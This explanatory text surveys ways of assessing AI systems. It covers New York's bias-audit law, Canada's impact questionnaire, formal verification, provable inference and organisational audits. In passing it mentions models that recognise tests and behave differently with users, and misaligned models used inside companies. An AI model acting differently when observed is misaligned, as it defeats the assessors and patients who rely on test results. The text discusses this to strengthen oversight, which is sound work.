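The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The original proposal covered most such tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, but the final version applies only to those that "substantially assist" or replace human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection twice delayed the law while writing detailed rules, and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

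An employer may not use a covered tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must publish a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

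The law sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that employers need not offer candidates another way to apply unless a different law requires one, for example for a disabled applicant. Candidates therefore have less choice than DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests when it describes a right to opt out.

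An auditor counts as independent only if they can judge impartially. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The employer still chooses and hires the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Getting access is difficult in practice because most employers rent their software from a vendor, which holds the data and the model but has no duties under the law.

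### The search for published audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and look for the documents the law requires. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

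The study doesn't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives the software's score a weight of 50% and the interview 30% needs an audit, but a company that buys the same software and reverses the weights doesn't. Each company decides for itself whether its tool is covered, with what *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered discretion", and outsiders can't see the weights.

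When an audit is missing, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call **null compliance**. The company may not use such software, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may be hiding an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers have a reason to hide low ratios, which could help someone sue them for discrimination. Several auditors told researchers in a related study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also found an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. In the remaining reports, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, while auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that guideline. Selective publication would produce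 this pattern, though the pattern doesn't prove it.

Gerchick and colleagues later gathered the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible, because one audit can report more than 20 ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues also found serious faults in the audits. At least one auditor tested a tool on made-up applicants with randomly generated scores. Others pooled data from several employers, as the rules allow, so a company could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. In 54% of the audits, some ratios were above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate.

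### Enforcement and what has changed since

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's summary of the findings, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) waited for complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. When DCWP reviewed 32 companies, it found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts bias audits under the law, also report incomplete documentation.

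These 17 cases come closer to showing non-compliance than the missing audits do, because the Comptroller's staff could compare what companies had published with what the law requires. Better reviews would catch more such cases, but wouldn't reach an employer that publishes nothing and considers itself exempt. After the audit, DCWP agreed to use interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate, which could help with such employers by letting officials see how much weight they give the score.

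By November 2026 the agency also had a new commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a research division for complex investigations, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

Federal policy has moved the other way. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, including those that contain the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a plan to withdraw its guidelines, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The opinion did not change the statute, and people can still bring private claims and state-law claims, as the National Law Review explains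 in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

New York's audits can continue without the guidelines, since the city defines the impact ratio itself. But the audits take their race and sex categories from a form that large employers file with the EEOC. In December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end that data collection, Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, so the city may need to write its own categories. Wright and colleagues thought the law would work partly because employers feared federal enforcement if they published bad results. The larger effect may be that employers, with less to fear, become more willing to publish their audits but have less incentive to fix the problems they find.

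### Canada's impact assessment

A bias audit relies on a system's results, so it can't show how a new system will affect people. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, addresses this problem with a questionnaire. Most federal departments must complete it before they use a system to make or help make administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. National security systems are exempt.

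The version in use in 2024 had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Officials answer most of them by choosing from a list, and each answer earns points. The risk questions cover why the department wants to automate the decision, how vulnerable the people affected are, whether anyone can explain the algorithm, where the data come from, and how long a decision's effects would last. The mitigation questions cover matters such as whom the department consulted, whether it tested the data for bias, and how people can challenge a decision.

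The department's risk score is a percentage of the maximum. If its mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the department may reduce the risk score by 15%. The final score sets the system's level, and higher levels carry greater duties.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Final decision | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | The system may decide alone | None |
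| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | The system may decide alone | At least one expert |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A person decides | At least one expert |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person decides | At least two experts |

Higher levels also bring stricter requirements for staff training and explaining decisions. Like the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, the scheme matches the rules to the stakes, but it uses points instead of legal categories.

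The 15% reduction can remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. Suppose a system that screens claims for disability benefits has a risk score of 58%, which puts it in Level III, where that requirement applies. If the department gives good enough answers about mitigation, the score drops to about 49% and the system may reject claims by itself. Consultation and data checks may reduce the chance of a wrong rejection, but a person who wrongly loses the benefit is harmed just as much.

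Departments must publish the results and update them when the system changes, but publication may be incomplete. In 2024, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario compiled a register of about 300 uses of AI and automation in the federal government. At the time, departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. As in New York, the gap does not measure law-breaking, because many of the tools did not make or support decisions about individuals, and some were older than the requirement. But Canadians could not tell from the published assessments which of the other tools needed one.

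### Audit-washing

Critics of both techniques worry about **audit-washing**, in which a company or agency uses a weak assessment to appear accountable. Gerchick and colleagues found claims in New York that support this concern. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything. A company can also choose the data or the version of a model that gives the best ratio.

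Canada's questionnaire is open to a similar objection, because the officials who answer it usually want their project to go ahead. Expert review provides some protection for projects rated Level II or higher, but the officials' own answers determine the level.

One reply is that a weak public audit is better than none. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores and the missing data only because employers had to publish something. This is a good argument for publication, but it is weaker if employers hide their worst results, because readers may then mistake a flattering sample for the whole market.

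*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers had stopped using the tools by September 2024, although the city had not enforced the law against anyone. This may or may not have made hiring fairer. No law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, so nobody can compare recruiters with the tools.

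Legislators can fix many of the faults. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep every audit in one public place. They also want auditors to report how much the missing data could change the result, and to follow published rules when they declare that a tool has passed. They concede that many of their proposals would be hard to carry out. Registration would make unpublished audits easier to detect, but only for tools that the law clearly covers, so the law's definition of those tools would have to change too. An employer in New York can satisfy Local Law 144 by publishing a bad result. Illinois has avoided part of the problem by regulating the outcome, and its law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

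## Mathematical and cryptographic proof

A mathematical proof can cover every case in a stated range, including untested ones, whereas behavioural tests and bias audits depend on the cases an assessor has. Formal verification uses proof to show that a system always has a given property. Cryptographers use proof more narrowly, to show which model produced an answer, regardless of whether the answer is good.

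### What a verifier does

In formal verification, an engineer gives a program called a verifier a mathematical description of how the system turns inputs into outputs, along with a **specification**. For a neural network, the description is its full list of weights and operations. The specification states which inputs matter and what must be true of their outputs. The verifier then proves that the specification holds for all those inputs, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

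Suppose a hospital pump gives patients a painkiller. A tiny network reads a patient's pain, x₁, and drowsiness, x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets the flow rate y in millilitres per hour. It has one hidden layer with two units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = 3 + h₁ − h₂

The hospital wants to be sure that the rate never exceeds 6. The verifier can work this out by tracking the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take:

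- 2x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2.
- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₂ does too.
- y is therefore at least 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 and at most 3 + 2 − 0 = 5.

Since 5 is below 6, this proves the claim for every possible reading. The method is a simple case of abstract interpretation, which *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes as a theory of sound approximation. "Sound" means the computed range contains every output the network can produce, though it may also contain outputs the network can't produce.

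Now suppose the limit is 4.5. The bound of 5 is too high to prove that the pump stays within this limit, but it doesn't show that the pump ever exceeds it. The bound is loose because it combines the largest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1, with the smallest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the range of x₁ at 0.5 and calculating a bound for each half. When x₁ is at most 0.5, h₁ is at most 1 and y is at most 4. When x₁ is at least 0.5, h₂ is at least 0.5 and y is at most 4.5, so the pump stays within the limit across the whole range.

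A cleverer method avoids the split by replacing the bend in h₁ with a straight line that lies on or above it, ⅔(2x₁ − x₂ + 1). This gives y ≤ 3⅔ + ⅓x₁ − 1⅔x₂, which is never more than 4. If the limit were 3.5, the verifier would report a counterexample, because a patient in severe pain who is fully alert (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0) gets exactly 4.

Larger networks need many more splits. Halving the range of each of 30 inputs just once produces over a billion boxes to check, which is why verifiers often run out of time.

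A proof covers only the requirements the engineer wrote down. For example, this network meets its specification even though it gives 3 millilitres an hour to a patient with no pain.

### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, most recently in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The tool combines splitting with straight-line bounds like the one above.

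The problems covered networks of very different sizes:

| What the network does | Parameters | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice obeys ten fixed rules |
| Labels sentences that users send to a chatbot | 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence get the right label |
| Predicts how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000–262,000 | The prediction moves in the right direction as readings change, and stays in the expected range |
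| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | The settings break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Classifies photographs | 138 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label |

In 2021 the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* noted that most work had dealt with small changes to images. Images are still common in the competition, but engineers now also submit problems from aviation, power systems and control.

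The sentence problems come closest to verifying a language model, but they are still far from it. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then labels the numbers. The verifier checks only the small network, for every point in a box around the paraphrases that the researchers generated. A patient's question may fall outside the box if it is worded differently, and nobody has verified the language model that does the conversion.

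Training a model to be easy to verify can also reduce its accuracy. For one set of problems, the organisers used image classifiers trained this way. One labelled 84% of its test images correctly. For 66% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled 57% correctly, and the provable share was 35%.

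An assessor should also ask which verifier produced a proof, because verifiers have bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Some of the competition's problems therefore contain deliberately hidden counterexamples, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold when the network runs.

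### Properties that nobody has specified

Language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, thousands of times more than the largest network in the competition. Even a verifier that could handle a model that large would need a specification to check it against. The pump's specification was a single inequality, but researchers have no agreed way to specify that a chatbot is honest.

Defining an honest chatbot as one that makes only true statements would count it as dishonest when it merely repeats an error from its drug database. It would also allow the chatbot to quote a drug's success rate and leave out its side effects, which can mislead people. Defining it as one that states only what it believes would require identifying a belief among the network's numbers, and there is no accepted way to do so. "Does no harm" is even harder to define, because harm depends on what people do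 with the answer. The maximum safe dose of paracetamol is useful to a parent with a sick child and also to someone planning an overdose.

Engineers could train a second network to score a chatbot's replies for harm and then try to prove that the scores never exceed some threshold. The second network would then be the specification. If it failed to detect a kind of harm, the chatbot could still cause that harm even though the proof was valid.

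Shaw explains the general difficulty by separating the world, where people have needs, from the machine, where engineers have code and specifications. A proof can show that code meets a specification, but people have to judge whether the specification captures the need, and they often disagree. Shaw retells a case from Cali, Colombia, where experts from eight disciplines tried to solve malnutrition. Nutritionists looked for the best diet at current prices, agronomists wanted higher yields, and public health specialists wanted cleaner water. Each group would have written a different specification for software meant to reduce malnutrition, and no proof could have shown which one was right.

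Narrower properties are often easier to state. If the medicines chatbot must enter every dose in a separate field, an ordinary program can block any dose above the label's maximum, and engineers can verify that program.

### The proofs for 123 software libraries

Proofs about ordinary software now take much less human work because AI can write them. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

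Claude turned fuzz tests into theorems. These tests are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 of these programs. Each proof shows that its program ends normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the theorem false.

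Nobody has to read 180 million lines or trust Claude's reasoning. As Kleppmann pointed out in *Prediction* (2025), it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker takes the specification and the description of the computer as given, so people still have to read both. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that these are becoming the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Their firm sells this kind of expertise, but the October proofs support their argument in two ways.

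First, the proofs apply to a simplified Linux computer with a RISC-V processor, while most laptops and servers use x86 chips and most phones use ARM. A week later, the security firm Zellic began to close this gap by publishing a proof for a complete x86 program. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) says he believes it is the first of its kind.

Second, a library that never crashes may still give wrong results. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would meet the specification. Google DeepMind proved more ambitious properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proofs, which cover ARM machine code, run to 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000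 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

None of these proofs is about how a language model behaves. Claude wrote the October proofs, but they describe the libraries, so an assessor can't use them as evidence that Claude is honest or safe. Similar proofs could help assure the software around a model, such as the chatbot's dose filter or the sandbox that confines an AI agent.

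### Proving which model is running

The day after an assessor tests the medicines chatbot, the supplier could switch patients to a cheaper model whose replies might look just as competent. The supplier could also give the assessor a better model than patients get. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that outside evaluators currently have no way to confirm that the model they tested is the one being served.

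The simplest tool is a **hash**, a short fingerprint that anyone with a file can compute. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. If the supplier publishes the hash of the tested model, it can't later pass off another file as that model. Hashing takes almost no computing power, but it doesn't show which file the supplier's servers are using.

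**Attestation** uses secure hardware to connect the hash to a running machine. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software being loaded. It then signs this hash together with a random number from the assessor, which prevents the supplier from replaying an old report. The assessor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the approved software. If the approved software loads only the audited weights, the assessor knows which model is running.

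Attestation adds little computing time. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* that running language models in the chips' secure mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7%. The weak point is the secret key, which someone with physical access to the server can extract. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that does this with a device that costs less than $1,000 to build. A supplier that runs its own servers has physical access to them, so an assessor who doesn't trust the supplier would also need to control or inspect the building.

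A **zero-knowledge proof** relies on mathematics instead of a chip. The supplier publishes a commitment to its model's weights, similar to a hash. With each reply, it sends a proof that weights matching this commitment produce the reply from the prompt. The person checking the proof learns nothing else about the weights, so the supplier can keep them secret.

Many proof systems let a checker verify billions of calculations without repeating them. They encode the calculations in a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 1, and test it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at a million points at most. If the checker picks from 2¹²⁸ possible points, a supplier that altered even one calculation has practically no chance of escaping detection.

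### What a zero-knowledge proof costs

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography firm StarkWare. The team demonstrated it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

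Pogorelec reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, one Nvidia H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The whole process uses about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

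If the medicines chatbot ran on this model and each of its million daily conversations were 1,024 tokens long, proving them all would take about 108 chips running continuously and produce 19 terabytes of proofs a day. The assessor needs only a random sample, and proving 10,000 conversations a day would take about one chip. If the supplier secretly sent 1% of patients to a cheaper model, even 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. Random checks work only if the supplier has to record each reply before it learns which ones the assessor will pick. The normal servers must also round numbers in the same way as the prover, or replies from the correct model might fail the check.

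The assessor must also trust FlashProve's own code. Its developers wrote one verifier in the proof language Lean and proved that it accepts only statements their theorem covers. A faster verifier, meant for everyday use, agreed with it on every test. The developers don't promise that their paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code match exactly. The program that produces the proofs is not formally verified. A bug in that program shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights.

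### From the audited model to the deployed one

With these tools, the assessor can connect a test result to the chatbot that patients use. The supplier commits to one model before the test begins. During the test, the assessor asks for proofs for randomly selected replies and checks them against the commitment. The published report includes the commitment, so the health service can run the same checks on live conversations. If the supplier updates the model, it has to publish a new commitment, so everyone can see that the old test result no longer applies.

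The commitment has to cover the chatbot's hidden instructions, dose filter and drug database as well as its weights, because its advice depends on all of them. This is easier with attestation, because the chip can measure all the software on the machine. A proof about the model alone would need separate commitments to the other parts.

These proofs stop the supplier from swapping models, but a model that recognises tests may still behave differently with patients, so the assessor also needs good tests.

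### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to go much further and prove that an AI system's effects on the world are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a number, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

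For the pump, the world model would describe how the drug builds up in the blood and slows breathing. The specification might require the chance of dangerously slow breathing to stay below one in a million per day. By the rule of three, a test would need about three million patient-days without an incident, while a proof might need none. Engineers might not have to verify the AI that designed the pump's controller. They could use an AI they don't trust and install its controller only if the verifier accepts it.

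Critics object that this moves the risk into the world model and the specification. Suppose the world model leaves out the sleeping pills that some patients take. The proof would still be valid, and those patients could still stop breathing. If the proof limits the risk to one in a million when the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the overall limit is just over 1%. Lowering the proof's limit to one in ten million would barely change that. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that descriptions of complex things such as the human body are too incomplete to support strong guarantees about the physical world.

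Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. But experts can read, debate and correct a world model, which they can't do with billions of weights. They can also build in caution, for example by assuming that every patient has taken sleeping pills. This argument is more convincing for some systems than for others. Engineers have well-tested equations for pumps, aircraft and power grids, and the Signal proofs used definitions of secrecy that cryptographers had refined for decades. A world model for a general-purpose assistant would have to predict what millions of people do with the assistant's answers, and nobody knows how to write one.

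## Auditing the organisation behind a system

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose assistant is safe, so people who rely on one also have to rely on the company that builds and runs it. In an organisational audit, an assessor examines who makes decisions at that company, what controls it uses, how it protects the model, and what it does when the model fails.

### What a model test leaves out

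Even if the medicines chatbot passes all 3,000 of its test conversations, the health service won't know whether an engineer can change the drug database without a second person's approval, whether anyone reads patients' complaints, or whether a bad result would have stopped the launch. If the supplier's managers had already promised a date, they might have gone ahead anyway.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating one part of a company, such as a single model, as if it showed the risk of the whole. In their view, risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. For example, a model may refuse every request for help with a weapon, but someone who steals its weights can retrain the copy until it stops refusing. The refusal test would still be accurate, but it would not show how well the company guards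 its servers. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, breaches of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

Developers also use unreleased models internally. Their staff may let a model write code and run experiments on company systems, often with more freedom than a customer would give it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the company's own models, treats catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as more likely to come from use inside the company than from use by customers. An audit that covered only released products would miss this larger risk.

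### An audit from start to finish

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have published a procedure for examining an AI system together with the organisation around it. They call it assurance, but it is also an audit in the usual sense because it ends in a grade against set criteria.

The auditor begins by finding a named person for each of six roles. Leaders set the goals, designers turn a business need into a technical problem, and developers gather data and train the model. Deployers fit the system into daily work, end-users act on its output, and affected communities live with the results. One person may have several roles. For example, patients are both the end-users of the medicines chatbot and the community it affects.

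A responsibility matrix then shows how far each role should be involved at each stage of the system's life, from deciding what problem to solve through to monitoring the system in use. A simplified matrix for the chatbot might look like this:

| Stage | Leaders | Developers | Deployers | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the chatbot is for | Decide | Advise | Advise | Give their views |
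| Choosing the drug data | Approve | Decide | Advise | No role |
| Testing | Approve the launch | Run the tests | Run a trial | Take part in the trial |
| Monitoring | Receive reports | Fix faults | Watch the results | Report problems |

The auditor uses the matrix to decide whom to question most closely on each topic. In the **interviews**, which lasted one to two hours in the researchers' trials, the auditor asks each person about the stages of the project and compares the answers. This can reveal gaps that no test of the model would, such as when deployers and developers each believe the other group is watching for bad advice.

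People forget things and have reasons to present their work well, so the auditor also collects the data, models, documentation and source code, including the code the team used to analyse its test results. If a developer says in an interview that the team tested the chatbot on questions about children's doses, the auditor can look for those questions in the test files.

Next the auditor grades the findings with a **maturity matrix**, a table that describes four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The matrix divides each stage into smaller topics, and the auditor grades each topic twice, once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome. One topic is whether the system suits the way the organisation works. Here a team is lagging on process if it never asked how staff do the job today, and lagging on outcome if staff are better off without the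 system. The two grades can differ. For example, a supplier might consult pharmacists carefully and still build a chatbot that slows them down.

The table leaves more to the auditor's judgement than its layout suggests. For the process grade on this topic, the intermediate and industry-leading descriptions begin with the same sentence, but the intermediate one adds that there is some room for improvement, and two careful auditors could easily disagree about whether there is. Kim and colleagues also meant the topics to count equally whatever the system does, but for a chatbot that advises on doses, poor monitoring is surely worse than an awkward fit with office routines.

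Finally, the auditor writes a **report** that gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The auditor did not get enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The first grade is useful because it gives a company that withholds its records a poor grade instead of none, but this only works if somebody publishes the report. The auditor also recommends improvements from the next level up in the maturity matrix and checks at the following audit whether the company has made them.

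### A document tagger and a housing tool

Kim and colleagues tried their procedure on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a private firm with more than 1,000 employees. The researchers interviewed four people who had worked on it. A leader told them that the business had been eager to show it was doing something with AI, and there had been little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The team had not properly consulted the employees meant to use it. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Those employees disliked the tool when they tested it, and the firm never deployed it.

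The second system, still in testing, was meant to improve how a large public agency allocates housing assistance. One of the seven people the researchers interviewed, an end-user, had wanted to know how the model would affect people later on but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and staff had trouble remembering old decisions. The document tagger had a similar problem, because the leader who described the pressure behind that project had joined later and had not taken part in the original decision. An auditor would want to confirm the leader's account with someone who had.

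Both cases suggest that auditors should start early. An outsider who asked at the outset which employees wanted the document tagger might have saved the firm the cost of building it. But the researchers came to this view in hindsight, and they did not test whether a company would listen to such advice.

The trials did not test the whole procedure. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they could not check whether the housing tool made accurate or fair recommendations. An auditor with only these interviews should probably have given the first grade on the framework's scale, inadequate access. The researchers also interviewed nobody who needed housing, and one end-user doubted that people in that position would understand the questions. The first trial was partly circular, because the researchers used its interviews to design the maturity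 matrix they then applied to the same system.

Six outside experts mostly thought the procedure was sound. However, they judged it after a ten-minute presentation, and the researchers had found them through their own contacts and referrals. One expert thought the framework was too high-level, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They say that showing the procedure improves AI systems would require assigning it to some projects at random and following them over time. PwC, an accountancy firm that sells assurance, sponsored the university centre that funded part of the work.

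Companies may not want such an audit. One expert, a lawyer at a car manufacturer, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, because its internal team would know the business and the system better.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company that wants a recognised certificate is more likely to use ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI.

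To meet the standard, a company's leaders must adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it. The company then assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society, decides what to do about them, audits itself, and corrects the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. The company must record which controls it has chosen and justify leaving out the rest.

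A certification body checks this in two stages. Its auditors first read the company's documents to see whether the management system is ready for inspection. Then they interview staff and sample records to find out whether people do what the documents describe. At the chatbot's supplier, an auditor might pick ten changes to the drug database and ask who approved each one. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year for a smaller check.

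Sampling can miss many violations. Suppose staff made 200 changes to the drug database last year and skipped approval for ten of them. An auditor who picks ten changes at random has a 59% chance of seeing only approved ones. The auditor may still notice the problem in interviews, but a clean sample of this size is weak evidence that staff always follow the rule.

The certificate gives the company's name, the standard, the dates, and the **scope**, which is the part of the organisation and its work that the auditors examined. A buyer should read the scope first, because a supplier could obtain a certificate that covers the department that makes its appointment-booking software but not the team that makes its chatbot.

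Even a certificate that covers the right team doesn't certify the model's behaviour, because the standard sets no maximum error rate and lets the supplier decide how much risk to accept. Suppose the supplier decides that one overdose recommendation in every 1,000 conversations is tolerable, writes down its reasons, measures the rate every month and reports it to managers. An auditor might challenge that decision, but could not cite a limit in the standard to overrule it. A rival with a much safer chatbot and no written procedures would fail the audit. The health service can treat the certificate as evidence that somebody at the supplier is responsible for noticing problems and dealing with them.

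Kim and colleagues place ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks that organisations mainly use to govern themselves. Independent certification makes this self-governance more credible to outsiders, but the organisation still chooses most of the goals.

### Repeated tests with AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a newer standard that covers both an organisation and its product. It applies to AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as issuing a refund as well as answer questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also insures companies against failures of their agents, introduced it in 2025. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers the organisation's policies and controls, but assessors also have to attack the agent itself to see whether it leaks data, gives harmful answers or takes actions it shouldn't. They repeat these technical tests at least every three months.

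Since 2026, companies have been able to pair AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, which many business customers already demand from software suppliers. In this examination, an independent accountant reports on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, matters such as privacy and the availability of its service. A Type 1 report covers the design of these controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

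A SOC 2 report could show the health service that only authorised staff had changed the chatbot's instructions during the year. But an authorised employee could still have made a change that let patients talk the chatbot into recommending a double dose. The technical tests might catch this failure, but they wouldn't show who caused it or whether the company could prevent another.

Quarterly tests still leave gaps. If harmful changes are equally likely on any day and the next test always catches them, a fault will go unnoticed for about six weeks on average, and for up to three months. If the supplier changes the model between tests, the results also can't be pooled, because each applies to a different system. Four quarterly tests of 750 conversations each, with no failures, would normally put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. If the model changed each time, the bound for each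 version is only 1 in 250.

### What auditors need to see

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets them examine. An auditor with only an ordinary user's account, which researchers call black-box access, can test how the system responds but can't find out why it responds that way or what the company knew. Brundage and colleagues list several kinds of non-public information that auditors of frontier developers should receive, in proportion to the scope of the audit. The table shows how an auditor could use each kind and what they would still have to take on trust.

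| Access | What the auditor could check | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model internals | Whether there are signs inside the model that it recognises tests | That customers use the same model |
| Training processes | Whether the training data included test questions | That the records are complete |
| Compute allocation | Whether a large training run was missing from the company's plans | That the logs cover every chip |
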